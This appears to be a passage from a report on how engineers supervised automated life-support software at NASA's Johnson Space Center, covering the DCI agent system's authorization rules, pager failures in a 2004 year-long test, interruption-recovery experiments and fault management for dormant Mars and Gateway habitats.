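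The other stages could adapt when one was out of service. When staff took the air evaporation system offline to change its wick, they could mark it as unavailable on the display. The reverse osmosis stage then sent its brine to an overflow tank, and the brine went back to the evaporation system once it was running again.

During the 1997 oxygen sensor calibrations, taking one sensor offline was enough to stop the software from acting on false high readings. Switching off the whole gas controller would also have worked, but it would have ended automatic management of the wheat's carbon dioxide. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, either a person or the software could take a sensor offline without interrupting automatic control.

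About midway through the water test, staff had to start purging individual tubes in the biological processor by hand. This often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The problem was different this time because the pressure readings were accurate. The control engineers changed the shutdown procedure to check first for a flag in the software's memory. If the flag was present, the software still issued the low-pressure warning but did not shut anything down. Staff set the flag by selecting "Purge By Staff" on the main display, and the software removed it after 20 minutes.

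Because of the timer, nobody had to remember to restore the protection. Without it, someone could have finished a purge at six in the evening, gone home and left the shutdown disabled all night. However, a purge lasting more than 20 minutes could still trigger a shutdown, and a real loss of pressure during those 20 minutes would produce only a warning. These were reasonable risks while a staff member was standing beside the tubes. But a Prime at home who didn't know about the flag might see the warning and conclude that the automatic shutdown had failed.

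### How DCI granted control

Suspending part of the automation prevents the software from interfering with a person, but two people can also interfere with each other. DCI's command authorization service was meant to prevent both. Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2004), in *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans*, describe how it worked for four activities:

| Activity | Preparation |
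|---|---|
| Clearing the biological processor's tubes by hand | Keep water flowing and suspend the shutdowns triggered by tube pressure |
| Running an extra cleaning of the reverse osmosis membranes | Shut down reverse osmosis |
| Replacing those membranes | Shut down reverse osmosis and put the stages before and after it on standby |
| Calibrating the biological processor's pressure sensors | Disconnect the processor from the later stages and put it on standby |

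For the extra membrane cleaning, the engineer told the software to do the work. The other three activities were manual. In each case the process was the same:

1. The engineer chose an activity, and the engineer's liaison agent sent the request to a central authorization manager.
2. Another program worked out which stages the activity would affect, using the control software's own models of the plant and its procedures. It also compared the current states of eight valves and ten pumps with the states the activity required.
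3. The manager granted or refused the request.
4. If the manager granted it and the engineer wanted to continue, the control software prepared the plant.
5. The engineer received a message that the plant was ready, and did the work.
6. The engineer released control, and the software resumed its normal operation.

Some preparation could involve valves that only a person could turn. For these, the software displayed a request and waited for the engineer to confirm that the valve was in position. Such valves don't usually have sensors, so the software couldn't check. An engineer who confirmed the wrong valve would give the software incorrect information about the plant.

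The rule for granting control allowed only one person at a time to command any part of the plant. A "part" could be the whole water system or one of its four stages. If Auth(*a*, *y*) means that person *a* has control of part *y*, and Sub(*y*, *x*) means that *y* belongs to *x*, then:

**Grant Auth(*b*, *x*) only if no other person *a* holds Auth(*a*, *y*) for any *y* where *y* = *x*, Sub(*y*, *x*) or Sub(*x*, *y*).**

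In other words, an engineer could not take control of something that a colleague already controlled, or of anything containing it or contained in it. Some examples:

| One engineer controls | Another requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse osmosis | Biological processor | Granted |
| Reverse osmosis | Reverse osmosis | Refused |
| Reverse osmosis | Whole water system | Refused |
| Whole water system | Post-processing | Refused |

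An activity that affected more than one stage, or the flow of water between stages, required control of the whole system. Someone replacing the reverse osmosis membranes would therefore block everyone else, even a colleague whose work would not have interfered. Martin and colleagues chose this cautious rule because they had no detailed models of the manual work, and two activities that needed compatible valve settings at the start could still conflict later. They found that the rule was not a disadvantage for the few activities they considered, but a larger team doing more kinds of work might have spent a lot of time waiting.

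When the manager refused a request, it listed the colleagues' authorizations blocking it and the valve and pump states that did not match. The engineer could then wait, ask a colleague to release control, or go ahead by hand with some idea of what might go wrong. An engineer who had just arrived might learn from the refusal that someone else was already replacing the membranes.

A strict lockout would be dangerous on a life support system, because a routine calibration could block an urgent repair. Accounts from 2004 differ on whether engineers could override a refusal. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that the service allowed this in an emergency. Martin and colleagues write that they were still building the override, along with a way to notify anyone it affected. The second account is probably more accurate about what existed, since it describes the service in much more detail.

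Engineers could bypass the service. Some commands sent through the software needed a password, but anyone in the laboratory could switch off a pump by hand. The service also assumed that everyone who logged in had the necessary skills. It could help colleagues avoid interfering with one another, but only if they chose to follow it.

The control software did not yet have to request authorization, so an engineer might start work while the software was performing a critical operation. Martin and colleagues planned to include the software in the scheme so that it could hold authorizations too.

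Returning the plant to its earlier state was also difficult. Suppose two engineers both need a feed pump off, and the second has overridden a refusal. When the first engineer finishes, restoring the earlier settings would start the pump while the second is still working on it. The developers had preliminary methods for deciding which changes to undo and which to leave until the other person had finished.

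Command authorization seems to have remained a prototype. The four activities concerned the biological processor and the reverse osmosis stage, but the 2004 test used only the post-processing system. Schreckenghost and colleagues list authorization among DCI's capabilities but do not report that it was used in that test. The engineers did use the notices, situation summaries, repair scheduling and location tracking. A service to guide them through repair procedures was still in development in 2005. The simpler methods of suspending part of the automation had worked in the earlier tests without DCI.

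### Experiments on catching up

The engineers' reports show that they used these tools, but not how well they understood the plant when they took over. Researchers have measured this more directly in experiments on other tasks, though mostly over much shorter periods.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people using an expert system for a navigation task. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much control participants had kept while the system was working was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. One possible reason for this loss is that people process information less actively when a machine makes the decisions.

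These participants lost awareness even though they were present, which suggests that having someone in the room is not enough. An engineer who has been asleep or at another job is likely to have a harder time. But the participants were there when the automation failed, so the experiment doesn't show how best to brief someone who was absent. It also couldn't show whether engineers forget how to run a plant after months of rarely doing so.

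Some researchers have proposed keeping people involved by giving them an intermediate amount of control, an idea explored in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Partial suspension at Johnson resembles this but served a different purpose, which was to give an engineer control for the length of a calibration or repair. It did little to keep the engineer involved during the rest of the week.

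#### A replay or a list of changes

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested ways to help people catch up after an interruption. Thirty-five participants watched a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft speeding up or coming within a certain distance of their ship. During each of a participant's three 15-minute sessions, the screen went blank three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

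The researchers divided the participants among five displays:

- **Baseline:** a map and the current data for a selected aircraft.
- **Basic replay:** the same display, with a button to replay events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed.
- **Marked replay:** a replay in which red triangles appeared on aircraft as they changed.
- **Markers only:** red triangles that stayed on the map until the participant reported the change.
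- **Change table:** a list giving the time of each change, the aircraft and what had changed. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map.

People with the change table responded 57 percent faster than those with the baseline display and missed no changes. They took an average of 10 seconds to respond to changes that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for the baseline and 32 for the basic replay. These times exclude the interruption itself. People using the basic replay reported only half the changes that had happened while they were away.

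The markers helped people find the aircraft that had changed, but the group using them made the most errors because they often had to guess what the change was. An engineer whose pager gives only the name of a stage is in a similar position. The table removed the need to guess by describing the change, much as a situation summary does.

Participants used the basic replay about 30 times per session, and did not use it less as the experiment went on, even though it made them slower. People can evidently keep relying on a tool that doesn't help them, so the Johnson engineers' reliance on DCI and their requests for more features show that they valued the software, but not that it improved their understanding.

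The comparison is more relevant to a water plant than it may seem from the short interruptions. Each two-minute interruption contained five or six changes, and the communication loss that CERA replayed from the water test began with five events. An engineer returning to a slow plant after several hours may therefore have no more changes to understand than someone returning to a busy airspace after two minutes. A replay would be even less practical for the plant, since six hours at 20 times normal speed would take 18 minutes to watch.

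Response time matters less at a water plant, because saving 13 seconds makes little difference to someone who needs an hour to reach the laboratory. The results on misses and errors are more useful, because an engineer who misses or misunderstands an event could attempt the wrong repair. But those results are a best case, since participants could find every change with the table only because the researchers had defined the important changes in advance and the software detected them. At Johnson, an engineer who trusted a summary could miss an event that nobody had defined.

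#### Supervising several drones

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), Scott, Mercier and colleagues argued that a better replay might work. They gave people a timeline with symbols marking past events. Selecting a symbol showed the map as it was at that moment. One version could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, they went to another room for about two minutes to find places on an online map. When they returned, they decided whether to change the drones' routes and reported the important events they had missed. Some students had the timeline with still images, some had the version with the animated replay, and the rest had neither. Everyone had a written message history with critical events in red.

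Students with either timeline reported 90 percent of the events, compared with 75 percent for those without one. Recovery times did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers describe the timeline groups as significantly more accurate on simple decisions at a threshold of 0.1, but the reported probability is 0.102, just above even that lenient threshold. With only nine participants across three conditions, one unusually good or careless student could have changed the averages considerably.

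For the harder decisions, an engineer may need the history of a fault as well as the current readings. In one case, a dangerous area had appeared on a drone's route and moved south during the interruption. The current map showed that the drone had to avoid it, but only the history showed that going around the north side was safer. Similarly, if a water tank is at half its normal level, an engineer may decide to wait if the level is rising but may need to act at once if it has been falling for three hours.

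The students said the timeline had too many symbols. Before changing a route, they looked mainly at targets and threats, and they used the drones' status changes only when writing their reports afterwards. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing the events most relevant to the supervisor's goals and possible actions. For an engineer deciding whether to drive in at night, water circulation around the microbes would go at the top of the summary, and a successful membrane cleaning could go further down. The engineer might need the cleaning record later to find the cause of a problem.

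#### From minutes to hours

Results from short absences are a risky basis for estimating the effect of a long one. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) reports experiments with interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes. In the situation awareness task, the effect on later performance did not increase linearly with the length of the interruption. One possible explanation is that performance suffers once an interruption passes a certain length, which is shorter for fast-changing tasks. If so, people might be able to leave a slow-changing water plant for longer than an airspace before they have trouble catching up.

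The experiments can't show how much longer. Six hours is 180 times as long as a two-minute interruption. The people in these studies probably still remembered much of what had been on the screen, and returned to the task on the same day. An engineer called at five in the morning may have slept since the last check, and one starting a week as Prime may not have looked closely at the plant for several weeks.

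## Which notifications failed in the year-long test of 2004

Summaries and group views help engineers only after they know that something has happened. In 2004, for the first time, engineers in charge of real life-support hardware relied on DCI to alert them.

The test of the post-processing system ran from January 2004 to January 2005. The hardware team wanted to compare different fillings for the ion exchange beds and to see how well the ultraviolet lamps removed traces of organic carbon. Schreckenghost and colleagues evaluated DCI during the same year. Its users were the control engineers, who still took weekly turns as Prime and Backup.

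With DCI, the engineers stopped checking the plant every three or four hours. Instead, the Prime's liaison agent was supposed to contact him if something important happened, such as a fault, a finished tank of water or a resin bed that no longer cleaned the water properly. The regular checks had limited how long a fault could go unnoticed, and without them that limit depended on a pager at night.

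DCI had never before run for more than a few hours at a time. The developers had demonstrated the paging sequence with a simulated pager server, so the demonstration could not have shown what happens when a pager's battery runs down.

### The morning of 28 January

DCI began operating in the water laboratory on 28 January 2004. At about 5:30 that morning, a loss-of-communication anomaly stopped the control software. This was the most critical anomaly that DCI could detect at the time.

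The software detected the fault, and the Prime's agent tried to page him, but the pager's battery was dead. The team had only one pager, which it passed to each new Prime. Several people reached the laboratory before the Prime and realised there was a problem. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, they decided not to call him because they assumed that DCI had already paged him. He learned of the fault when he got to work at 9:00, three and a half hours after it began.

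Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted the software to alert the Backup automatically if the Prime could not respond. But the Backup had no pager, so he also found out only when he came to work and logged in. With a pager, he would have known well before leaving home.

The colleagues' assumption was reasonable, since DCI was supposed to page the Prime and they had no sign that the page had failed. In earlier tests, people had coordinated by phone when something broke, so someone who found the plant stopped would probably have called the Prime. The new system failed to reach him and also made his colleagues less likely to phone him, though a call would have worked.

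When colleagues trust the pager and don't call, the Prime can be more likely to miss a failure. Suppose that one page in ten fails, and that colleagues who find a stopped plant call the Prime seven times in ten. He hears from neither source in 3 percent of cases if they call regardless of the pager, but in 10 percent if they never call because they trust it. These figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A display in the laboratory showing that nobody had acknowledged the page would have given the colleagues a reason to call.

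The delay was no shorter than the two hours that a check every four hours takes, on average, to find a fault. The consequences were probably mild, because the designers had built each layer of the control software to take safe action if it lost contact with the others, and the post-processing system contained no microbes. In the 2001 plant, the microbes could survive for five hours without feed water, and a stoppage of three and a half hours, plus an hour for travel and repair, would have used up most of that time.

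The team made several changes after these early experiences:

- Every control engineer got a pager.
- DCI sent critical notices through more than one channel, such as email and pager, because the team could not tell which one an absent engineer would be able to receive.
- The team reminded staff to telephone even if DCI had sent a page.

Extra pagers help most if they fail independently. If three pagers each have a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. The chance is much higher if everyone leaves their pager at the office over the weekend. Email helps an engineer who is at a computer but is unlikely to wake one at 5:30 in the morning. The instruction to telephone added no expense, and it would probably have been enough on 28 January. At night, though, there might be nobody in the laboratory to make the call.

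### Two false alarms

DCI reported two more losses of communication, on 25 February and 7 April. Both were false alarms, which the Prime learned to recognize by checking the group view and phoning the Coordinator.

Schreckenghost and colleagues conclude that DCI was effective at distinguishing false alarms from real ones. In the procedure they describe, the software reported both kinds, and the engineers worked out which were real. DCI helped by showing where the Coordinator was, which no sensor in the plant could measure.

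The group view could also mislead the Prime, because it showed each engineer wherever they had last logged in to DCI. If the Coordinator started work in the laboratory without logging in, the Prime might see him at his office and mistake a false alarm for a real one. If the Coordinator had logged in at the laboratory and then left, the Prime might think he had caused a real fault. The view greyed out the picture of anyone offline, which gave some warning. The phone call was a better safeguard, because the Coordinator knew what he had been doing.

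Two of the three alarms were false, and an engineer may respond more slowly to the next one if they think the Coordinator caused it. The team could have prevented some false alarms by having the Coordinator mark the control system as under maintenance for a limited time, much like the "Purge By Staff" setting in the earlier test.

### The drills of 2 and 4 March

Because there were so few real faults, the team simulated an anomaly on 2 March and again on 4 March, and let the control software, DCI and the engineers respond.

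The engineers knew exactly when the fault of 2 March would occur, so the drill tested the procedure more than their alertness. It showed that DCI's plan allowed too little time for engineers to travel from offices outside the space center and restore communication. The planner could reassign a task that an engineer had not completed, so with such a short estimate it might have given the repair to the Backup while the Prime was still traveling.

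The team didn't tell the engineers what time the 4 March drill would happen. It chose a moment when the Prime was in an important meeting at the space center and the Backup was in a meeting elsewhere. The engineers still resolved the problem in about an hour.

This drill also showed that the pager messages meant little to someone who could not see the rest of DCI. In the DCI schedule, for example, the repair task appeared in red with the name "restore". An engineer who had just read the notices would know what to restore, but someone who saw only that word on a pager during a meeting would have to guess whether to leave the meeting.

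Engineers who received a new task also found it helpful to know why, such as which anomaly had occurred or that the Prime had not responded. A Backup who knows that the Prime has not responded has a much better reason to leave a meeting. All of this would fit in fewer than 100 characters, as in this invented page: "05:30 Water polisher control stopped. Needs reset at lab. Prime not responding."

A fault at 5:30 in the morning with a dead pager is worse than the drill of 4 March, which Schreckenghost and colleagues describe as a worst case. The drill was a hard case for a working day, but both engineers were presumably awake and had taken part in another drill two days earlier.

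Two drills are also too few to reliably reveal occasional pager failures. If one page in ten fails and each drill depends on one page, there is an 81 percent chance that both pages arrive. With one unannounced page a week for a year, the chance of seeing no failures would fall to about 0.4 percent. Weekly pages would also have given the engineers a reason to keep the pager with them.

### Pagers that people had no other reason to carry

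By the end of the test, Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded that pagers were not reliable for infrequent but critical messages, and they list this among their more surprising results. Engineers who didn't need a pager for anything else forgot to carry it, change the battery or turn it on. In some cases they learned of an anomaly as much as 10 hours late.

The longest delays probably came after everyone had a pager, since the delay on 28 January was only three and a half hours and both of the other communication alarms up to early April were false. If so, the changes made after the first incident did not solve the problem. They would have helped when one pager in the group was dead or when someone at the laboratory saw the fault. But if a fault occurred at 11 pm and the Prime and the Backup had both left their pagers switched off, it could still go unattended until nine the next morning.

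Ten hours is much longer than the three or four hours between checks in the old routine. However, DCI could still have reduced the average delay. If a fraction *p* of pages fail and each failure costs *D* hours, the average delay is about *p* × *D*, ignoring the minutes that a successful page takes. With a check every *T* hours, the average is *T*/2. Paging therefore gives a shorter average delay when:

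*p* < *T* / (2*D*)

If a failed page causes a 10-hour delay, paging is faster on average than checking every four hours as long as fewer than one page in five fails.

The average is a poor measure for equipment that needs a quick response. The next table gives the figures for the microbes in the earlier plant, which would have died if their feed water had stopped for more than about four hours without anyone noticing. It assumes that one page in ten fails and that a failed page leaves a fault unnoticed for 10 hours unless a scheduled check finds it first.

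| Arrangement | Average delay | Faults unnoticed for more than four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check every four hours, day and night | 2 hours | 0% |
| Check every six hours, day and night | 3 hours | 33% |
| Pager only | 1 hour | 10% |
| Pager and a check every six hours | 18 minutes | 3% |

The failure rate is invented because Schreckenghost and colleagues give only the longest delay, not the share of pages that failed. But whatever the failure rate, a few scheduled checks protect against the long delays that a pager alone can allow. The checks take up some of the time that DCI was meant to save, so a team would have to decide how much the protection is worth, which may not be much for a water polisher between tests.

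People understandably neglected the pagers, which rarely went off. Silence could mean either that the plant was healthy or that the pager was dead. Deep Space 1 avoided this ambiguity by sending a tone that meant all was well. The Johnson team could have sent a test page at the same time every day, so that an engineer who did not receive it would know to check the battery. This would have revealed a dead pager within a day, though it would have added one more routine message.

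The team planned to investigate cell phones instead. This was sensible, because someone who uses a phone every day will notice a dead battery and will usually have the phone nearby. A phone would not help if its owner silenced it at night.

### Keeping DCI itself running

DCI could not page users while it was down. At first, the developers restarted it three or four times a week to install new versions, and by spring about once a week. From June 2004 to January 2005, they restarted it every 11 days on average, and it sometimes ran for as long as 30 days. Some restarts were routine, to clear stored data and improve performance. DCI was typically down for less than 10 minutes, and the developers added a notice to warn users beforehand.

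Restarts took up ten minutes in every 11 days, so a fault that began at a random moment would have had roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of falling within one. This was a minor risk compared with a forgotten pager.

Running DCI for weeks exposed problems that shorter demonstrations had not. When developers shut down part of an agent, some of it stayed in memory, so old services seemed to reappear after a restart. Because the laboratory had few spare computers, the developers also had to move most of DCI's Java programs from several machines into a single process. To do this safely, they rewrote code that would have let different people's agents share data that should have been separate. The move reduced the computing power needed, but one crash could now stop many parts of DCI at once, as the data server failures described earlier had done.

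Another fault put duplicate tasks in people's schedules on the day after a loss of communication. The duplicates disappeared at a later update, so the team didn't have to take DCI down while it worked on a fix. Until the fix was ready, the Coordinator started an extra update by hand on the morning after each loss. This was a reasonable workaround for a rare event, although the Coordinator had to remember to do it.

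The restart figures measure only how long DCI was off, not how long it ran with a faulty rule or a broken detector. To an engineer, an agent that had filtered out an important notice would have looked the same as one with nothing to report.

### Where notices went missing

A notice can fail at any stage between the fault and the engineer's decision to act. The problems from the year fall into five groups:

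| Stage | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Bugs in the event detection software, and two false alarms | Developers fixed bugs and revised definitions, and the Prime phoned the Coordinator |
| Routing | Notice specifications that needed tuning to reach the right people, and an error in tracking logins | Developers tuned the specifications and made logging out end every session |
| Device | Pagers with dead batteries, switched off or left behind | The team bought more pagers, used more channels and planned to try cell phones |
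| Human assumption | Colleagues who thought the page had arrived | The team told staff to telephone anyway |
| Message content | Pages that meant little on their own | The team learned to include the task and the reason for it |

The login error could have made a routing problem look like a device problem. If it had sent an urgent notice to an empty office while the engineer was at home with a working pager, a team that saw only the late response could easily have blamed the pager. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not report such an incident.

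In the spring of 2004, the researchers wrote that the agents could "reliably notify" engineers about important events. In 2005 they reported that notification worked reliably once they had tuned the specifications, but that pagers were unreliable. These statements are compatible if notification means sending the right message to the right address. On 28 January the software apparently did this, but the Prime remained unaware for three and a half hours. A supervisor needs a measure of the time from the start of a fault until somebody knows about it.

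The researchers emphasised pager problems most, but pager failures were also the easiest to discover. DCI recorded the events its programs exchanged, and the engineer knew when he first saw the notice, so the team could calculate the delay. If the software failed to detect a fault, it would send no notice, and if it sent a notice only to the wrong person, the right person would have no reason to look for it. The team could have searched for such cases by comparing the plant's raw data and the control software's logs with the notices each engineer received. Without such a comparison, the year's results can show that pagers were a serious weakness, but not how much worse they were than detection or routing.

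### Whether engineers recovered faster

The incidents described in the spring account provide little support for its claim, based on anecdotal evidence, that DCI's planner could shorten recovery by assigning repairs automatically, compared with coordination by phone. On 28 January, a phone call from the laboratory would have been faster than waiting for the Prime to arrive. During false alarms, the Prime used the phone to find out what was happening. The drill of 4 March is the best evidence for the claim, but nobody ran the same drill with phones alone, so it isn't clear how much of the hour the planner saved.

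There was no comparison group, and the earlier water test is a poor substitute because it involved four connected stages and many more kinds of failure. Real anomalies were also too rare for a good comparison. In the ten weeks from 28 January to 7 April, the most critical alarm went off three times, only once for a real anomaly. The team also ran fewer water tests in April because the hardware engineers had trouble building reliable models from the data they already had.

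The team could have run more drills, simulating the same fault each week and alternating between the planner and a phone list, and recorded how long people took to accept the repair and to finish it. Ten or twelve unannounced drills, some of them at night, would have been more informative than a year of waiting for faults.

Some of the users were apparently also developers. The spring account refers to the people with pagers as "our group", and its example of the group view includes an engineer called Carroll, as in co-author Carroll Thronesbery. People who built a system know its vocabulary and can work around its faults, so engineers from outside the project would probably have had more trouble with a cryptic page. Developers also have reasons to judge their own software favorably. But the overlap makes the pager result more convincing, because if people with a stake in the project forgot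 to change batteries, others probably would too.

*Teams of Engineers and Agents for Managing the Recovery of Water* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) described the deployment to artificial intelligence researchers at a symposium in March 2005. That July, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues told life support engineers in *Aiding Supervision of Automated Life Support Systems* (2005) that DCI "ensures safe, effective operations". "Ensures" is too strong for a system whose users sometimes learned of anomalies 10 hours late. The test better supports the narrower claim that engineers with other jobs could supervise one stage of a water plant for a year without checking it every few hours.

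According to the September 2005 account, software like DCI would let NASA safely shift more responsibility to astronauts. A crew living next to its equipment could hear an alarm through a loudspeaker, so forgotten pagers would be less of a problem than they were for the Johnson engineers. But the crew would depend on the equipment for air and water, and might not be able to wait 10 hours if the alarm failed.

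## Habitats that stand empty for months and what their controllers are told, 2005 to 2026

An engineer at Johnson Space Center who received a page that made no sense could drive to the laboratory and look at the hardware. Nobody can inspect a spacecraft in orbit around Mars in person, and the people responsible for it may go weeks without contact.

In *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) worked through a scenario for NASA in which a crew flies to Mars, leaves its ship in orbit while it works on the surface, and later needs the ship to get home. The mission spends about 500 days at Mars. Ships and habitats in plans like this one are empty for most of their lives.

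Engineers call the empty period "dormancy", which is a little misleading because most systems keep running much as before. Life support changes the most. With nobody inside, the oxygen supply can be turned off, which reduces the risk of fire, and the water recovery system can probably be turned off too. Heating and humidity control have to stay on because frozen pipes or condensation could damage other equipment.

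In an empty ship, some faults, such as contaminated drinking water or too much carbon dioxide, can wait until shortly before the crew returns. But no one is aboard to inspect the ship, take samples or make repairs. On the International Space Station, the crew does much of this work, and controllers on Earth do nearly all the data analysis.

### Time to criticality and reduced awareness

Badger and colleagues use four measures to work out how much a system must do without people:

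- **Mean time between commands:** how often people must send planned commands or respond to known kinds of fault.
- **Mean time between interference:** how often people must step in for something nobody planned for.
- **Mean time between telemetry:** how often the ground must receive data to monitor the system adequately.
- **Time to criticality:** the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations, if no person responds.

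They found that how much autonomy the ship needs depends most on time to criticality and on how much signal delay and limited bandwidth reduce situation awareness on the ground. The table compares current performance, mostly on the space station, with what the Mars mission would need.

| Task | Ground needs data every: now | Mars mission | Time to criticality: now | Mars mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
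| Managing water | Minutes | Months | Minutes for a leak, weeks for poor quality | Hours for a leak, months for poor quality |
| Conditioning the air | Minutes | Weeks to months | Minutes to months | Hours to months |
| Suppressing fire | Seconds | Hours | Seconds | Hours |

If routine water data were needed only every few months but a leak could do serious damage in hours, ground controllers could not rely on those data to discover a leak in time. The software would have to detect the leak and send an alert, backed by a regular all-clear signal like Deep Space 1's.

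The study assumes that the ship circles Mars about every two hours and spends one of those hours behind the planet, out of contact with Earth. Once during the mission, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars and blocks nearly all communication for two to three weeks. In that period, the crew on the surface could still respond to an emergency when the ship was within range of their radio, but they would have left the ship months earlier and would be doing another job.

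Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar requirement for Gateway, a small station that NASA then planned to put near the Moon, much closer to Earth. People would be aboard for only a few months a year. When empty, the station had to be able to run for up to 21 days without contact with the ground.

### A leak behind Mars

People on Earth can prevent the damage only if

C > W + D + U

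where C is the time to criticality, W the time spent waiting for contact, D the total travel time of the signals, and U the time people need to understand the fault and choose a response. At Johnson the drive to the laboratory took the place of W and D.

In this invented example, a water pipe starts leaking just as the ship goes behind Mars. A signal takes 20 minutes each way, and the team on Earth needs an hour in total to understand the leak. The two right-hand columns show what happens if the first data are enough, and what happens if the team has to ask for more readings halfway through its hour.

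| Minutes after the leak starts | First data are sufficient | Team needs more readings |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Ship reappears and sends data | Ship reappears and sends data |
| 80 | Data reach Earth | Data reach Earth |
| 110 | Team is still working | Team decides what to request |
| 120 | Ship goes behind Mars again | Ship goes behind Mars again |
| 140 | Team chooses a command | Team is waiting |
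| 180 | Command reaches the ship | Request reaches the ship |
| 200 | | New readings reach Earth |
| 230 | | Team chooses a command |
| 300 | | Command reaches the ship |

The request delays the command from three hours to five, although it adds only 40 minutes of signal travel and no thinking time. The rest of the delay comes from missing the periods when the ship is in view. If the leak becomes critical after four hours, only the first team saves the equipment. A relay satellite would shorten the waits, but the request would still add 40 minutes.

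A leak on the space station today can become critical within minutes. Around Mars, a leak would do its damage before the ship came back into view, however good the team was, so the software has to close a valve or stop a pump itself. This safing delays the point at which the leak becomes critical, perhaps from minutes to days, which gives people time to deal with the cause.

The long blackout differs because W alone is two or three weeks. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, reports that the space station has averaged 1.7 vehicle incidents a year that required urgent diagnosis. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a three-week blackout would be about 9 percent. An empty ship might have fewer incidents, since it is smaller and has no crew to disturb things, or more, since nobody aboard can fix small problems before they grow.

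### Turning readings into events

The first transmission can save hours if it contains the right information, but a low-bandwidth link can't carry every reading. TRACLabs, a Houston company, developed software to turn sensor data into events that people or other programs can use. *Data Abstraction Architecture for Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz, describes the software. David Kortenkamp had also co-written the main account of the Johnson water test.

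An engineer builds a network of small processing steps by connecting them on a screen. One network watched five carbon dioxide sensors in a simulated lunar cabin:

1. Take one reading a second from each sensor.
2. Wait until all five readings have arrived, and group them.
3. Look for any reading that doesn't fit with the rest.
4. Count the readings that don't fit.
5. Send an event to the display if the count has changed.

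Five sensors sampled once a second would produce about nine million readings during Gateway's 21 days alone. If one sensor failed during that time and did not recover, this network would send a single event about it. Each step can also add its result to the message and keep the earlier data, so whoever receives the event can see the readings behind it, much as DCI's expandable summaries allowed. Engineers can trim this detail if the link has too little bandwidth, but they may have to ask for it later.

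The network has some blind spots. If all five sensors drifted upward together, none would stand out. If one sensor recovered in the same second that another failed, the count would stay at one and the display would receive nothing new.

Bell and colleagues tested two networks with BioSim, a NASA life support simulation. The first detected a carbon dioxide sensor that they had deliberately made fail. The second turned pressure and oxygen readings into named airlock states, such as "normal" and "vacuum", and waited for the readings to settle before reporting a state. A control program used these reports to prepare the airlock for a spacewalk. Both networks worked, but BioSim advances in one-hour steps, so the tests were weak evidence of how the networks would handle faults that develop in minutes. Bell and colleagues left connecting the software to data from a real NASA vehicle for future work.

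### Causes, effects and lost redundancy

On a conventional spacecraft, one failure often sets off many alarms because each affected component raises its own, and controllers have to trace them back to the original fault. In *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work*, McCann, Spirkovska and Smith describe an Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) that does much of this tracing for controllers.

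ACAWS has a model of which components depend on which others. McCann and colleagues explain the reasoning with a simplified pump that has three sensors:

| Electric current to the pump | Pump speed | Water flow | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The power controller has failed |
| Normal | Low | Low | The pump has failed |
| Normal | Low | Normal | The speed sensor has failed |

An engineer who saw only the pump speed would get the same reading in all three cases, though one needs a new power path, one needs a new pump, and one needs no urgent action.

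Sometimes the sensor readings fit two causes. In one of the paper's examples, a failure in either of two power converters could explain them. ACAWS marks both as suspects and divides the other affected equipment into items that have lost function whichever converter failed and items that may still work. A controller can start planning around the certain losses before anyone has found the cause.

To settle the question, ACAWS recommends a test in which a crew member points a camera at an outside spotlight and switches it on. Only one of the converters powers the spotlight, so if the light stays off, that converter has failed. A ground team might manage this test in an empty habitat with a movable camera. Other tests would require physical work, so the cause would stay uncertain until a crew arrived. Badger and colleagues recommended that NASA study using robots as mobile sensors, which would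 help with such diagnoses.

ACAWS also marks components that still work but have lost a backup. If a power port sticks in the off position, current can flow through a second port and keep everything downstream running. A display of present readings would look normal until the next failure, which could shut down the whole branch. Marking the lost backup is therefore valuable to someone who checks the system rarely.

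McCann and colleagues expected more specialists to be on call during long missions instead of in support rooms, and wanted displays that would bring them up to date quickly. They illustrate their displays with a hypothetical controller who learns by simulating failures and later handles a real one. An added module highlights scheduled crew activities that a failure would disrupt.

Frank reports a larger test with data from the first test flight of Orion, NASA's crew capsule, in 2014, from before launch until after landing. The developers combined recordings of normal operation with simulated signs of failure. ACAWS ran on a laptop and monitored about 2,500 data items for some 3,500 kinds of failure, updating once a second. Flight controllers judged that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures quickly and respond more accurately. That is encouraging, but it is an opinion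 about future use, and Frank doesn't give diagnosis times with and without the software.

### Software that replans around a fault

An empty habitat also needs something to act on the diagnosis. NASA's Ames Research Center combined fault management, planning and plan execution in a Vehicle System Manager and tested it on a simulated empty habitat. According to Frank, the test centred on a 55-minute eclipse, when the habitat's solar panels had no sunlight and it had to ration power among 13 pieces of equipment. The software monitored 208 data items, could respond to 159 faults, and made a new plan every five minutes or whenever something failed.

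The developers used eight scenarios, some with faults and some without. Frank describes the set-up but gives no success rate, so this is best treated as a demonstration. Gateway's 21 days without contact would have been about 550 times as long as the eclipse, so faults that build up slowly, or several that interact over a week, could not have appeared.

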